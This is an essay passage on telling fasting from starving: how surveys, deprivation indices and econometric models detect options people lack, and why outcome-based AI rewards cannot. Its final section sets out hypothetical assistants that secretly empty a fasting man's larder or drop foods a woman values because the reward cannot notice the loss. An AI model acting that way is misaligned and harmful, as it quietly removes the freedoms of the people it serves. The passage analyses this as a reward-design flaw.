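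Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume a good deal about how options get onto a person's list. Barseghyan and colleagues, who studied car insurance, assume almost nothing about this except that every household chose from at least some minimum number of deductibles, so they get a range of possible answers instead of a single figure.

Much of their evidence that some deductibles were missing comes from households that chose a $200 deductible. In their data, raising the deductible from $100 to $200 saved a household exactly as much on its premium as raising it from $200 to $250. A household with a 9% chance of a claim would expect to lose $9 from the first increase and only $4.50 from the second, so if it prefers $200 to $100, it should also prefer $250 to $200. The same holds for virtually every household in the data at any reasonable level of caution. Yet 15.2% of the households chose $200, more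 than chose $100 and $250 combined.

Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that either $100 or $250 was not among the options these households considered. But a household that chose a middling amount because it looked appealing, or that misread the price list, would also appear to lack options.

Their results also show how stronger assumptions narrow the estimates. They estimated how much a household of average caution would pay, beyond the expected loss, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. When they assumed only that each household chose from at least three deductibles, the answer was between $62 and $307. When they assumed that the missing deductibles were missing purely at random, it was between $115 and $117. When they let each deductible have its own chance of being available, it was between $211 and $216. The two narrow answers can't both be right, and their precision comes from a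 guess about how the lists of deductibles were formed.

This method would be a poor way to detect starvation. Barseghyan and colleagues note that their model has no empirical content if people may have only one option, since any choice could then be the only one available. The food survey has two options, so requiring everyone to have at least two means assuming that nobody starves. The method would correctly classify the religious man as fasting, but it would also count the poor woman as fasting. Assuming that everyone who can eat does eat leads to the opposite error, counting the religious man as starving. The model can allow for some people with a single option, but only if the researcher already knows an upper limit on how many there are.

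### Offering people food

If food became cheap enough, the poor woman would buy some and the religious man would not. A free meal is the extreme case. Suppose a relief agency picks half the people in a village at random and offers each of them a meal. That day, 20% of the people without the offer go hungry, compared with 4% of those with it. Because the agency chose at random, the two halves should otherwise be alike. The offer therefore kept 16% of the people who received it from going hungry.

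If none of those 16% had food at home, *L* is at least 16%. The remaining 4% refused a meal, and the agency doesn't know whether they had food before the agency came. So *L* is between 16% and 20%, whereas the survey alone shows only that it is between 0 and 20%.

The agency learns much less about individuals. It cannot tell which hungry people in the half without the offer would have accepted a meal, or which people who ate in the half with the offer would otherwise have gone without. It knows who refused, and those people are fasting now, but some of them, like the devout man in the famine, may have been starving until the agency arrived.

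An offer can also change more than whether someone has food. A proud man with an empty larder may refuse charity, which would make *L* look smaller. A man who has only stale bread at home and has chosen not to eat it might accept a hot stew, which would make *L* look larger. A mother might take the meal and give it to her child, so she counts as hungry with or without the offer.

### The gain from going out

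Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, try to estimate how well off people would be if they did something they are not doing. They use panel data, which follow the same people over time, on whether elderly people in Japan go out or stay at home. Kambayashi, Gotoh and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Capability Approach to Data about Going-Out/Staying-Home Activities (2)*, studied the same behaviour in a Japanese suburb among people with disabilities, people receiving care and people over 65.

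The 2026 study uses a fixed-effects model, which compares each person with herself. If a woman's well-being is 7 when she goes out and 5 when she stays in, the difference is 2, and anything about her that never changes, such as a cheerful temperament, cancels out. The average of such differences estimates the effect of going out. Gotoh and Kambayashi interpret this effect as the difference in welfare between an activity and its alternative, which they define as "unfreedom".

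This gap seems to measure what an option is worth, not whether a person has it. Two women might both gain 2 points from going out, but one can go whenever she likes and the other only when her daughter is free to push her wheelchair. Their gaps are the same, although the second woman is much less free. A third woman who is equally content indoors and outdoors has a gap of zero, even if she is locked in.

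The gap is still useful because it measures how much a person would lose if the better option disappeared. But to measure her actual loss, we also need to know how often the option is missing. If the gap is 2 points and the woman in the wheelchair is stuck at home three days in ten, she loses an average of 0.6 points a day. The panel may give a good estimate of the gap, but we cannot tell from a record of the days she stayed at home on which of them she could have gone out.

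A fixed-effects estimate also leaves out the people who matter most, those who never go out, because they have no days out to compare with their days at home. Applying the average gap to them anyway means assuming once more that similar people are alike. People may also go out mainly on days when they already feel well, and a fixed-effects model doesn't correct for this because it removes only permanent differences between people.

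The method might well distinguish Sen's two people if it were applied to food, since the religious man may feel better when he fasts and the poor woman presumably feels worse when she goes hungry. But it would distinguish them by how they feel about hunger, so their gaps could be the same if the poor woman has become reconciled to hunger and is as calm as he is.

Comparing groups also requires a rule for combining individual results. Gotoh and Kambayashi use several, from a utilitarian rule to one inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, and the ranking of groups varies significantly with the rule. Suppose the two members of one group score 2 and 8 for capability, and those of another score 4 and 5. The first group ranks higher by average score, but the second ranks higher if groups are judged by their worst-off member.

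Silva-Leander, in *Measuring Freedom*, proposes studying what people choose and how they choose it, instead of trying to measure options that nobody observed. The idea draws on Immanuel Kant's account of autonomy. It could help researchers distinguish a man who fasts after long reflection from one who fasts because his friends expect it. But they would still have to find out whether either man could have eaten.

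## Asking people why they went without

The simplest way to find out whether a hungry person could have eaten is to ask her why she didn't. Her answer can add information missing from a record of outcomes, and several official statistics on hunger and poverty already depend on such answers.

### A hunger survey that leaves out fasting

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) measures access to food with eight yes-or-no questions called the Food Insecurity Experience Scale. They cover the past twelve months and range from worrying about food, to eating only a few kinds of food and skipping meals, to going a whole day without eating. In FAO's *Food Insecurity Experience Scale Survey Modules*, each question on the twelve-month list includes the same cause, a "lack of money or other resources", with small changes in wording.

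This phrase excludes the religious man. He has gone a whole day without eating, but not for lack of money, so he answers no, while the poor woman answers yes. In *The Food Insecurity Experience Scale*, Ballard, Kepple and Cafiero (2013) explain to translators what each question is intended to mean. They note that the questions about going hungry and going a whole day without food do not refer to dieting, or to fasting for health or religious reasons.

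The wording matters most where many people fast. In Niger, the translators turned "a whole day without eating" into being unable to eat from sunrise to sunset. Most people in Niger are Muslim, and observant Muslims eat nothing during daylight in the month of Ramadan. If the survey had asked only whether people had gone without food from sunrise to sunset, most adults could truthfully have said yes.

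The scale also gives a more natural result for the mother who goes hungry so that her child can eat. Pettit's test counts her as fasting, but she skipped the meal because the household was short of money, so she answers yes on the survey.

The devout man who keeps his vow through a famine is harder to classify. If an interviewer asks whether he went a whole day without eating because of a lack of money or other resources, he will say no, since his vow would have kept him from eating anyway. He could not have eaten, but the question is about why he didn't eat, and a person can lack the option to eat without that being the reason. Another of the eight questions, whether his household ran out of food for lack of money or other resources, may still identify him, because he can answer it without considering his vow.

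The scale covers only economic obstacles. The interviewer's prompt in IPUMS MICS's *Food Insecurity Experience* defines a lack of resources as having no means to grow, buy or trade for food. Someone with a full kitchen who isn't eating because of severe depression or anorexia would answer no.

In 2025, about 2.1 billion people, or 25.8% of the world's population, experienced moderate or severe food insecurity, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). An estimated 7.8%, or about 645 million people, were undernourished that year. Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million for that estimate.

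Undernourishment means taking in too little food energy. FAO uses national figures on food supplies, consumption and energy needs to estimate how common it is, without asking anybody why they went short. The method also doesn't show which people are undernourished.

The food insecurity figure is the larger of the two even though it leaves out people who fast. FAO's *Measuring hunger, food security and food consumption* explains that people with poor access to food may still get enough energy by living on cheap, filling food or cutting back on other needs. The threshold for moderate food insecurity is also fairly low. A person at that threshold has an even chance of reporting that, for lack of money, she ate less than she thought she should. At the threshold for severe food insecurity, she has an even chance of reporting a whole day without food. Because the two estimates measure different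 things, we can't use the gap between them to work out how many people fast.

### Poverty and the Sunday joint

British researchers had argued about the same problem decades earlier, when measuring poverty. The sociologist Peter Townsend held that people are poor when they lack the resources to live as others in their society ordinarily do. In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he measured this with an index of twelve signs of deprivation. A person scored a point for each sign, such as having no refrigerator or not taking a week's holiday away from home in the past year. Other signs included having no outing for entertainment in the past fortnight, eating fresh meat on fewer than four days a week, usually going without a Sunday joint and not having a cooked breakfast on most days. Townsend treated a score of five or six as strong evidence of deprivation.

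The economist David Piachaud objected in 1981 that people may go without many of these things by choice. A prosperous vegetarian who has toast for breakfast and likes to spend her evenings and holidays at home would score five. Piachaud thought that choosing not to eat meat was of no interest to anyone concerned with poverty, but that having little opportunity to buy it was a different matter. Sen makes the same distinction between fasting and starving.

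Townsend's data did contain a partial answer, because scores on his index rose steeply below a certain level of income. Taste is unlikely to explain this, since a dislike of holidays, refrigerators and birthday parties would all have to begin at the same income. But this defends the index only as a measure of groups. It doesn't show whether a particular household goes without a Sunday joint because it is poor or because it is vegetarian.

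Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley dealt with the objection by asking people why they went without. In the survey for *Poor Britain* (1985), people who lacked an item could say that they did not want it or that they could not afford it. Only the second answer counted as deprivation, so the prosperous vegetarian no longer counted as deprived. They also kept only the items that most people in their survey called necessities, and classed people as poor if they could not afford three or more.

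The European Union's current indicator of material and social deprivation follows the same principle. It has thirteen items, and a person counts as severely deprived if at least seven apply to her. For personal items such as two pairs of properly fitting shoes or a regular leisure activity, she can say that she has it, that she cannot afford it, or that she lacks it for some other reason. Only being unable to afford it counts as deprivation. The food question is directly about the option, whether the household can afford a meal with meat, chicken, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every second day, so the religious man can truthfully say yes in the middle of his fast.

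Whether a family answers "cannot afford" depends on what it is unwilling to give up. A family that says it cannot afford a holiday could often pay for one by selling the car or eating worse. It usually means that it can't have the holiday together with the other things it regards as necessary. This fits the idea of a capability set, which contains combinations, but it also means that two families with the same income and needs may answer differently because one of them regards a car as a necessity.

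The answer "some other reason" is a bigger problem, because people who give it may not have chosen to go without. Burchardt and Le Grand (2002), in *Constraint and Opportunity*, note that location or discrimination may prevent people from having something they could pay for. Disability can do the same. In Sen's bicycle example, a disabled woman who can't ride might well say that she has no bicycle for some other reason. A survey that counted only "cannot afford" as deprivation would treat her like someone who prefers to walk.

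### Who is out of work by choice

Burchardt and Le Grand compared what people say with a separate estimate of their opportunities. They used a 1998–99 British survey of working-age adults to study how many of those without paid work had chosen to be without it. This group included the unemployed, students, carers, early retirees and people who were ill.

They made the familiar assumption that similar people have similar options, and estimated each person's chance of being in work from the records of people like him or her. If someone was not working despite having at least an average chance for his or her sex, they took this as a sign that the person had chosen not to work.

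People disagree about which characteristics to match, since a characteristic should count as a constraint only if it is beyond the person's control. Nobody can change her age, but she might be able to retrain or move house. Burchardt and Le Grand therefore added the possible constraints in layers, starting with the least controversial. Their figures give these shares of people without work who seemed to have chosen it:

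| Factors treated as beyond a person's control | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| The same, plus health | 25% | 47% |
| The same, plus education and work history | 20% | 31% |
| The same, plus local conditions and family | 20% | 25% |

Recognising more constraints changes which men seem to have chosen not to work, as well as how many. With only the first layer of constraints, 43% of these men were disabled, compared with 5% when all the layers were included. In the smaller group that remained, 82% owned their homes. These men seem much more likely to have had real alternatives.

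Burchardt and Le Grand then started from the opposite assumption, that nobody had chosen to be out of work, and looked for evidence that some people had. They counted full-time students as having chosen. They also counted people who said they did not want a job, unless circumstances seemed to explain the answer, as they might for someone who had given up looking. According to CASE's *Constraint and opportunity* (2002), a summary of the study, this method classed 39% of the men and 42% of the women as out of work by choice. Only 8% of the men and 13% of the women were classed this way by both methods.

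For men, this overlap is no larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated methods that picked out 20% and 39% of the men would agree on about 8% of them. For women, chance would produce an overlap of between 10% and 11%, and the actual overlap is only slightly larger. On these figures, Burchardt and Le Grand could infer almost nothing about whether a man had a good chance of a job from the fact that he had apparently chosen not to work.

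The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A young man may sincerely prefer studying to working even if nobody in his town would have hired him. Of the men whom the full model classed as out of work by choice, 37% described themselves as unemployed. Some of them had probably been unlucky, and others may have faced obstacles that the survey did not record.

Burchardt and Le Grand need both methods to agree before they are confident that someone is voluntarily out of work. This fits Sen's view that fasting requires both being able to eat and choosing not to. But the resulting 8% for men may be too low, because men with a below-average chance of a job may still be able to get one. Nearly half the men whose chance was below average in the full model were in work.

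### Five kinds of question about options

Surveys contain many other questions that bear on what people are able to do. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, divide the resulting indicators into five kinds. The examples here paraphrase questions that they discuss or used:

| What the indicator records | Example |
|---|---|
| Opportunities in a person's surroundings | Can you use a car or van when you need one? |
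| Personal abilities | How difficult do you find it to make lasting friendships? |
| Constraints | Does anything prohibit you from using contraception? |
| What a person does, and her reasons | Do you eat meat, chicken or fish twice a week? If not, is that by choice? |
| What happened to her, on the assumption that nobody would want it | Have you ever been the victim of a violent assault? |

In 2005, Anand and colleagues put more than sixty questions to about 1,000 British adults from an opinion pollster's panel. A statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers produced six groups. The smallest, with 8% of the sample, did badly on nearly every indicator. Just over half of its members had health problems that limited their daily activities, and the group had the lowest average income. At least for some people, then, a shortage of options in one part of life seems to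 go with shortages in others.

The answers about violence show that outcomes can mislead us about people's options. Men were much more likely than women to report an assault that was neither sexual nor domestic (34% against 12%), but women reported much more fear of walking alone after dark. Some women may have avoided assault by staying in, in which case their lower rate would partly reflect an option they had lost. We therefore can't infer from the assault rates alone that men were less able to go about safely.

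Anand and colleagues also found that seventeen of their indicators had a statistically significant association with life satisfaction. Most had little to do with money. However, one was whether people had recently been thinking of themselves as worthless. This is hardly an option, and it is so close to being unhappy that the association isn't surprising.

The survey takes people's reasons into account for meat but not for holidays. Someone who eats no meat by choice gets the same score as someone who eats it, which answers Piachaud's objection. The holiday question asks only whether people normally take a week away from home each year. Anand and colleagues interpret the answer as showing whether people can afford a holiday, so a rich man who doesn't take one because he hates travelling counts as unable to afford it.

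Religion causes a similar difficulty. The question about contraception gives religious beliefs as an example of something that might prohibit its use. A woman who avoids contraception for religious reasons may therefore count as constrained, while one who avoids meat for such reasons may count as having chosen. Either description could be right for a particular person, but whether Sen's religious man counts as free to eat depends on which one is used.

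### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

Adaptive preferences can make a sincere answer misleading, even when the question is well designed. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes how the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the problem with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought this change happens unconsciously, so the fox would be sincere if he told an interviewer that he didn't want any grapes, and Mack and Lansley's method would record that he chose to go without.

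Burchardt and Le Grand mention this objection to Mack and Lansley's method, and give the example of a woman who is struggling financially and says she does not want a second home. She may never have thought of wanting one because it seems so unrealistic. The error matters more for ordinary necessities. If people who have been poor the longest are the most likely to say "don't want", a survey will undercount poverty most in that group.

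The hunger questions are partly protected against the effect of lowered expectations. FAO classes three of the eight as subjective, including whether a person ate less than she thought she should. A woman who has grown used to one meal a day might answer no to that question. The other five are about events, such as running out of food or going a whole day without eating, which she could report accurately however little she had come to expect.

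The Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd examined how adaptation affects measures of poverty in *Sour Grapes* (2006). In *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, Crettaz and Suter (2013) compared several measures using a Swiss survey that followed the same people from 2006 to 2010. They found that adaptation often distorted subjective indicators, but the amount varied greatly from one indicator to another. Townsend's deprivation measure was robust, as were people's ratings of their general life satisfaction and an index of Halleröd's that gives more weight to items that more people consider necessary.

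It makes sense that Townsend's measure did well, since his original index never asked people what they wanted. Omitting that question protects a measure from sour grapes, but it also means counting the prosperous vegetarian as deprived. She would no longer be counted if researchers asked what people wanted, but they may then also miss a poor woman who has given up hoping for meat.

The Swiss result may not apply to much poorer countries. A survey that follows people for five years is well suited to detecting when someone lowers her expectations after losing a job, but it is less likely to detect adaptation in a woman who has expected one meal a day since childhood, because her wants may not change during the survey.

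### Pride, hope and missing information

People may also give a reason they know to be false. A proud man with no food at home may tell an interviewer that he is fasting. A mother who fears the government will take her children away has a strong reason not to say they missed meals. Such answers would make hunger look less common than it is.

The hope of getting help has the opposite effect, since a person who expects food aid may exaggerate her difficulties. FAO advises telling people plainly that their answers won't affect any benefits, and avoiding interviewers whom they associate with aid programmes. This should reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but it won't do much to stop a proud man from understating his difficulties, since he wasn't expecting aid.

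An honest person can also be wrong about her options. The hungry woman who hasn't heard of the relief kitchen will say that she went without food because she lacked money. Her answer is true, although she could have eaten at the kitchen. A man who has never looked up the price of a train ticket may likewise say that he can't afford to visit his sister when he can.

Anand, Krishnakumar and Tran (2011), in *Measuring welfare*, point out that an optimist may imagine more opportunities than a pessimist in the same situation. If optimists are also happier, reported options and happiness will be correlated even if having more options does not make people happier.

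They tried to correct for this with a survey of 976 adults in Argentine cities. Their model assumes that personality, which cannot be observed directly, affects both how satisfied people say they are and how many opportunities they report. It uses answers to questions about traits, such as being anxious or outgoing, as indirect evidence of personality, and estimates how strongly reported opportunities are associated with satisfaction after allowing for it. Several were still associated with satisfaction, including how safe people felt and whether they judged for themselves what a good life is.

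This correction improves an estimate of how options affect happiness, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether a particular pessimist had more or fewer options than she reported. Personality may change a person's options as well as her description of them, since a confident woman may get a job that a timid one would not. If so, removing all of personality's influence would also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

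### How far to trust a stated reason

A person's reason for going without food and her ability to eat are separate facts, so there are four possible cases:

| | Could have eaten | Could not have eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to go without | Religious man | Devout man in the famine |
| Wanted to eat | Woman who hasn't heard of the relief kitchen | Poor woman |

Asking people why they went without separates those who wanted to eat from those who did not. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving also depends on whether they could have eaten, so an interviewer has to ask what would have happened if they had wanted to. Asking both questions would be an easy improvement on surveys that offer only "cannot afford" and "do not want", because both can be true of the same person.

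People can probably say why they went without more reliably than they can say whether they had an alternative. A man fasting for religious reasons knows why he is fasting, but he could be wrong that there is bread in his larder, because thieves may have taken it. How reliable such a belief is depends largely on how the person formed it. A woman who went to the shop this morning and could not pay has tested whether she could buy food, while a woman who stopped applying for jobs ten years ago is guessing whether an employer would hire her now.

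Even imperfect answers can narrow the estimates considerably. Suppose that 20% of a population is undernourished, and that an interviewer asks each of these people whether they could have eaten properly if they had wanted to. Three quarters of them (15% of the population) say no, and the rest (5%) say yes. Without these answers, the share of the population who could not have eaten properly, *L*, might be anything from 0 to 20%. If every answer is correct, *L* is 15%. If up to a fifth of each group is mistaken or untruthful, *L* is between 12% and 16%. If up to half of each group is, *L* is between 7.5% and 17.5%.

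The researcher still has to assume a limit on how many answers are wrong, but this is easier to check than an assumption about how many people prefer to go hungry. She could visit a random sample of the people who said they could have eaten, look in their kitchens and find out what the nearest shop charges for bread. An empty kitchen would be strong evidence that the answer was wrong, though a full one would not prove the answer right, as the case of anorexia shows.

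## Why a system trained on outcomes cannot detect lost options

An interviewer can ask a hungry man whether he could have eaten, but an AI system that looks after him may be trained without regard to his answer. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The designer specifies the reward directly or fits it to people's judgements, and training favours policies that earn more reward on average.

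### Same outcomes, same reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the outcome came about. If a policy *π* leads to outcome *o* with probability *ρ*(*o* given *π*), its expected reward is

the sum, over every outcome *o*, of *ρ*(*o* given *π*) × *r*(*o*)

The policy affects this sum only through the probabilities of the outcomes. If each outcome is as likely under one policy as under another, the two policies have the same expected reward, whatever *r* is. This holds even if one of them has removed every option that the people affected were not using. In the same way, no score based only on nourishment can distinguish Sen's fasting person from his starving one.

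Suppose an assistant runs the religious man's household, and its reward depends on what he eats and how content he is. It could give away all his food on the first day of his fast and restock the larder an hour before the fast ends. If he never looks in the larder, he eats what he would have eaten anyway and is just as content. The reward is therefore the same, even though on Sen's account he was starving rather than fasting while the larder was empty.

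When a full larder and an empty one earn equal reward, training gives the assistant no reason either to empty the larder or to keep it full. Any small advantage to emptying it is therefore enough to make the assistant do so.

Recording more of what happens doesn't always help a system detect lost options. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One of the most general can rank policies by the probabilities of all the histories they might produce. But Subramani and colleagues prove that even this one can't express a preference between two policies that behave identically in every situation that ever arises.

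Two assistants might keep the same bread in the same locked cupboard. One would hand it over if the fasting man asked, and the other would refuse. He never asks, so a film of every minute in the house would be the same in both cases, although he could have eaten in only one. Ranking the policies themselves could separate the two assistants, because the ranking could depend on what each would do if he asked. But Subramani and colleagues suspect that objectives this general are impractical to train on.

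### A kitchen with three foods

Another assistant stocks a woman's kitchen with three foods, *x*, *y* and *z*. She eats *x* every day, and the meal is worth 8 to her. The assistant's daily reward is the value of her meal minus 0.15 each for keeping *y* and *z*. The reward is 7.7 if it stocks all three foods and 8 if it stocks only *x*, so training favours removing *y* and *z*, and would do so even if the saving were a thousandth of a point.

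If she does not want *x* every day, the loss of *y* will eventually show up in what she eats. Suppose she wants *y* on 5% of days, and on those days *y* is worth 10 to her and *x* is worth 8. Without *y*, she loses 2 points on each of those days, or 0.1 a day on average. Removing *y* saves 0.15 a day, so training still favours removing it. If removing it saved only 0.05 a day, training would favour keeping it.

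So lost options can show up in outcomes, but only at their instrumental value, which here is the value of the better meals she would have had. Suppose she also likes being able to choose *y* on the other 95% of days, and this is worth another 0.1 a day to her. The reward leaves that out. Having *y* in the kitchen is then worth 0.2 a day and costs 0.15, so the assistant should keep it, but training favours removing it because the reward counts only 0.1 of its value.

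Someone who accepts elementary evaluation would reply that *y* was never worth more than 0.1. The example shows that a designer who uses this reward has adopted this view, perhaps without noticing, but it does not refute the view.

In practice, training may miss even the 0.1. The chance that she never wants *y* during a 30-day trial is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Her preferences may also adapt. If she stops wanting *y* after a year without it, the measured loss falls to zero and removing *y* appears harmless.

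### Untried actions and unchosen options

The assistant may also lack information about actions it has not tried. If it has never stocked *y*, it has no data on whether the woman would eat it. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that do not look best. The assistant could stock *y* for a few months and record whether she eats it.

By exploring, the assistant learns what its untried actions would lead to, but the options the woman doesn't choose still don't affect its reward. Suppose it has tried every way of stocking the kitchen for years, and she has eaten *x* every day under all of them. It can now predict exactly what she eats under each plan, but since the plans differ only in cost, it still earns the most reward by stocking *x* alone.

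An assistant can have both problems at once. After it removes *y*, its data no longer show which days she would have eaten *y*. If her tastes change and she begins to want *y* half the time, only a new trial or a complaint will reveal the change.

### Tasks that depend on what could happen

Some instructions are explicitly about possibilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of telling an agent that it should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent can obey without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could or must be. For example, the Eiffel Tower is brown, but it is a modal fact that it could have been another colour.

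An ordinary reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), depends on the state *s* that the agent is in and the action *a* that it takes. A modal reward, *R*◇(*s*, *a*, *τ*), also depends on the transition function *τ*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Because *τ* covers actions that the agent does not take, the reward can depend on what was possible. Skalse and Abate prove two things about the relation between these rewards:

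- For any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order.
- No ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that one ordinary reward would already have given the same rankings everywhere.

The first result is easy to prove. If the designer knows *τ*, she can calculate the modal reward for every state and action and use those values as an ordinary reward. In the kitchen example, if the woman can get *y* only from the cupboard, the designer could subtract a point whenever the cupboard contains no *y*.

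The rule can fail when the environment changes. If the woman moves to a flat above a shop that sells *y*, an empty cupboard no longer deprives her of it, but the rule would still penalise the assistant. If someone locks her kitchen at night, she can't get *y* during those hours even when the cupboard is full, and the rule would impose no penalty.

Skalse and Abate therefore think the first result has little practical use. To make an agent stay able to return to its starting point, a designer would have to list by hand every state from which it can return. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that a designer can set a task without knowing the environment in that much detail.

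Applying the theorem to the woman's options requires another step, because "could" in these examples refers to what the agent itself could do. To the assistant, the woman is part of the environment, and *τ* describes how she behaves. If she never takes *y*, the probability that she eats it may be zero whether she declines it or can't reach it. The designer would have to model the actions available to her separately from her habits, perhaps by treating her as a second agent.

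Skalse and Abate also outline a way to train agents on many modal tasks. While learning its main task, the agent would estimate how well it could do at certain side tasks, such as getting back to the start, and its reward would depend on those estimates. They left building and testing this method to later work, and there seems to be no published implementation yet. The comparison of 17 kinds of objective, which Skalse co-wrote, did not include modal rewards. Researchers have done more work on particular objectives that protect options, such as penalties for side effects.

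### Learning from what people choose

A designer who cannot write down a good reward may try to infer one from people's behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that many methods for doing this fit one model, in which a person tends to choose the options with the highest reward. The probability of each choice follows the formula that Andreassen and Di Tommaso used for Italian women's activities, which weighs an option's score against the scores of everything on the menu. Here the score is the reward multiplied by *β*, which measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If *β* is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best option. The system works backwards from her choice to the rewards that would make it likely. Because the formula includes every option on the menu, the system must know or assume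 what else she could have chosen.

Some kinds of feedback come with a known menu of options. A person who picks the better of two chatbot answers has a menu of two. In other cases the menu is implicit. Someone who demonstrates a task could have demonstrated it in many other ways, and someone who switches a robot off could have left it on. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from a row of shoes by the front door, since somebody must have chosen to line them up. They warn that if a designer gets an implicit menu wrong, the robot may draw worse conclusions.

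The kitchen example shows how large this error can be. Suppose *β* is 1 and the assistant thinks *x* is equally likely to be worth one point more or one point less to the woman than *y*. If both foods are available, each day she eats *x* multiplies the odds that she prefers it by about 2.7, so after ten days the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if the cupboard contained only *x*, she would have eaten it whichever food she preferred, and the odds should still be even.

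An assistant that removes *y* but still assumes that a woman can choose it will become almost certain that she does not want it. Similarly, a robot that treats the poor woman's empty larder like the row of shoes might conclude that she likes it empty.

### What happens when the assumed menu is wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly coloured packet of peanuts because she has not noticed a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

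A robot's list of a person's options can include some she did not have or leave out some she did. Freedman and colleagues also distinguish cases in which the best option was available to her from cases in which it was only on the robot's list. They set aside cases in which she chooses an option missing from the list, because the robot can then detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour.

They tested the effects in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best path from her own menu, and a simulated robot used that path to infer how much she cared about avoiding lava and about spending time on the grid. The robot made the inference twice, once with her real menu and once with a wrong one. Freedman and colleagues then measured regret, the amount of true reward that the robot lost by acting on the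 second inference instead of the first. They generated six pairs of menus for each kind of error in each world:

| Best option | Error in the robot's menu | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Really available | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Really available | Adds unavailable options | −0.04 |
| Really available | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's menu | Adds unavailable options | 0.228 |
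| Only on the robot's menu | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong menu. Some errors helped by making the robot more confident of something true. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed menus turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either menu and each swap is equally likely.

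In the last row, the regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, which happens when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's menu. In one example, she had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's menu left out the path she had rejected and included several shorter paths with less lava. The robot concluded that she preferred a long walk through as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of what she wanted.

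Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large menu. This seems reasonable when the best option is usually available, but it is bad advice when the person being observed is deprived. The poor woman's only option is to eat little. If a robot assumes that she could also have eaten normally, her choice is the worst on that menu, and the robot will infer that she prefers hunger. Adding more good meals to the assumed menu makes this worse, because she then appears to have refused them all.

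The average results may also be too optimistic. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the menus at random, so errors in one direction could offset errors in the other. Errors about poor people's options may not cancel out if designers tend to overestimate those options. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot was not given this information. Its regret was 0.666, even though the two menus differed by only one path.

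### Inferring limits and preferences together

If a system does not know which options a person had, it could try to infer them as well. Recent work on this problem usually looks for constraints, meaning what a person or robot cannot or must not do. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) assume an expert whose goals are known and who always does as well as the constraints allow. They prove that any course of action that would have scored higher must break a constraint.

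Their method makes small changes to an expert's recorded actions, predicts the results with a learned model, and treats changes that would have scored higher as probably forbidden. In four simulated mazes, it recovered the forbidden areas much better than an earlier method that also had examples of possible violations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap between the inferred and true areas was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the earlier method.

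This works for the poor woman, provided the system already has information that she wants to eat. But it can't detect whether the religious man has food, because outcomes don't show whether a person had an option they would have rejected anyway.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn constraints and preferences at the same time. They simulated two kinds of walker crossing a small grid. One kind liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. They gave their program ten unlabeled paths from each kind, shuffled together. The program sorted the paths by apparent taste and looked for squares that both kinds seemed unable to enter. The idea is that people with different tastes are unlikely to avoid the same place unless something keeps them out.

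The program found the water, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to visit them. In 50 tests, it found about 96% of the forbidden squares on average, and about 87% of the squares it marked were forbidden. A version that assumed everyone had the same tastes did nearly as well, at 94% and 86%, so accounting for different tastes did little to help find the barriers.

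The results also depend on how much evidence the program requires before it marks a square as a wall. Shah and colleagues note that if the threshold is too low, the program marks squares that the walkers merely dislike, and if the threshold is too high, it misses real walls. In Sen's example, the first error would count the religious man as starving, and the second would count the poor woman as fasting. The program also assumes that everyone faces the same constraints, which is true of walkers on one grid but not of Sen's two people.

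According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), earlier methods must be given either the goal behind people's behaviour or separate labels for judgements about the task and about safety. Ordinary records of what people do rarely include the goal or such labels.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a sensible medical decision can also look like a mistake if the records omit something the decision-maker knew. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. A similar calculation might show that the poor woman's behaviour would make sense if her larder were empty, but it could not show whether the larder was empty.

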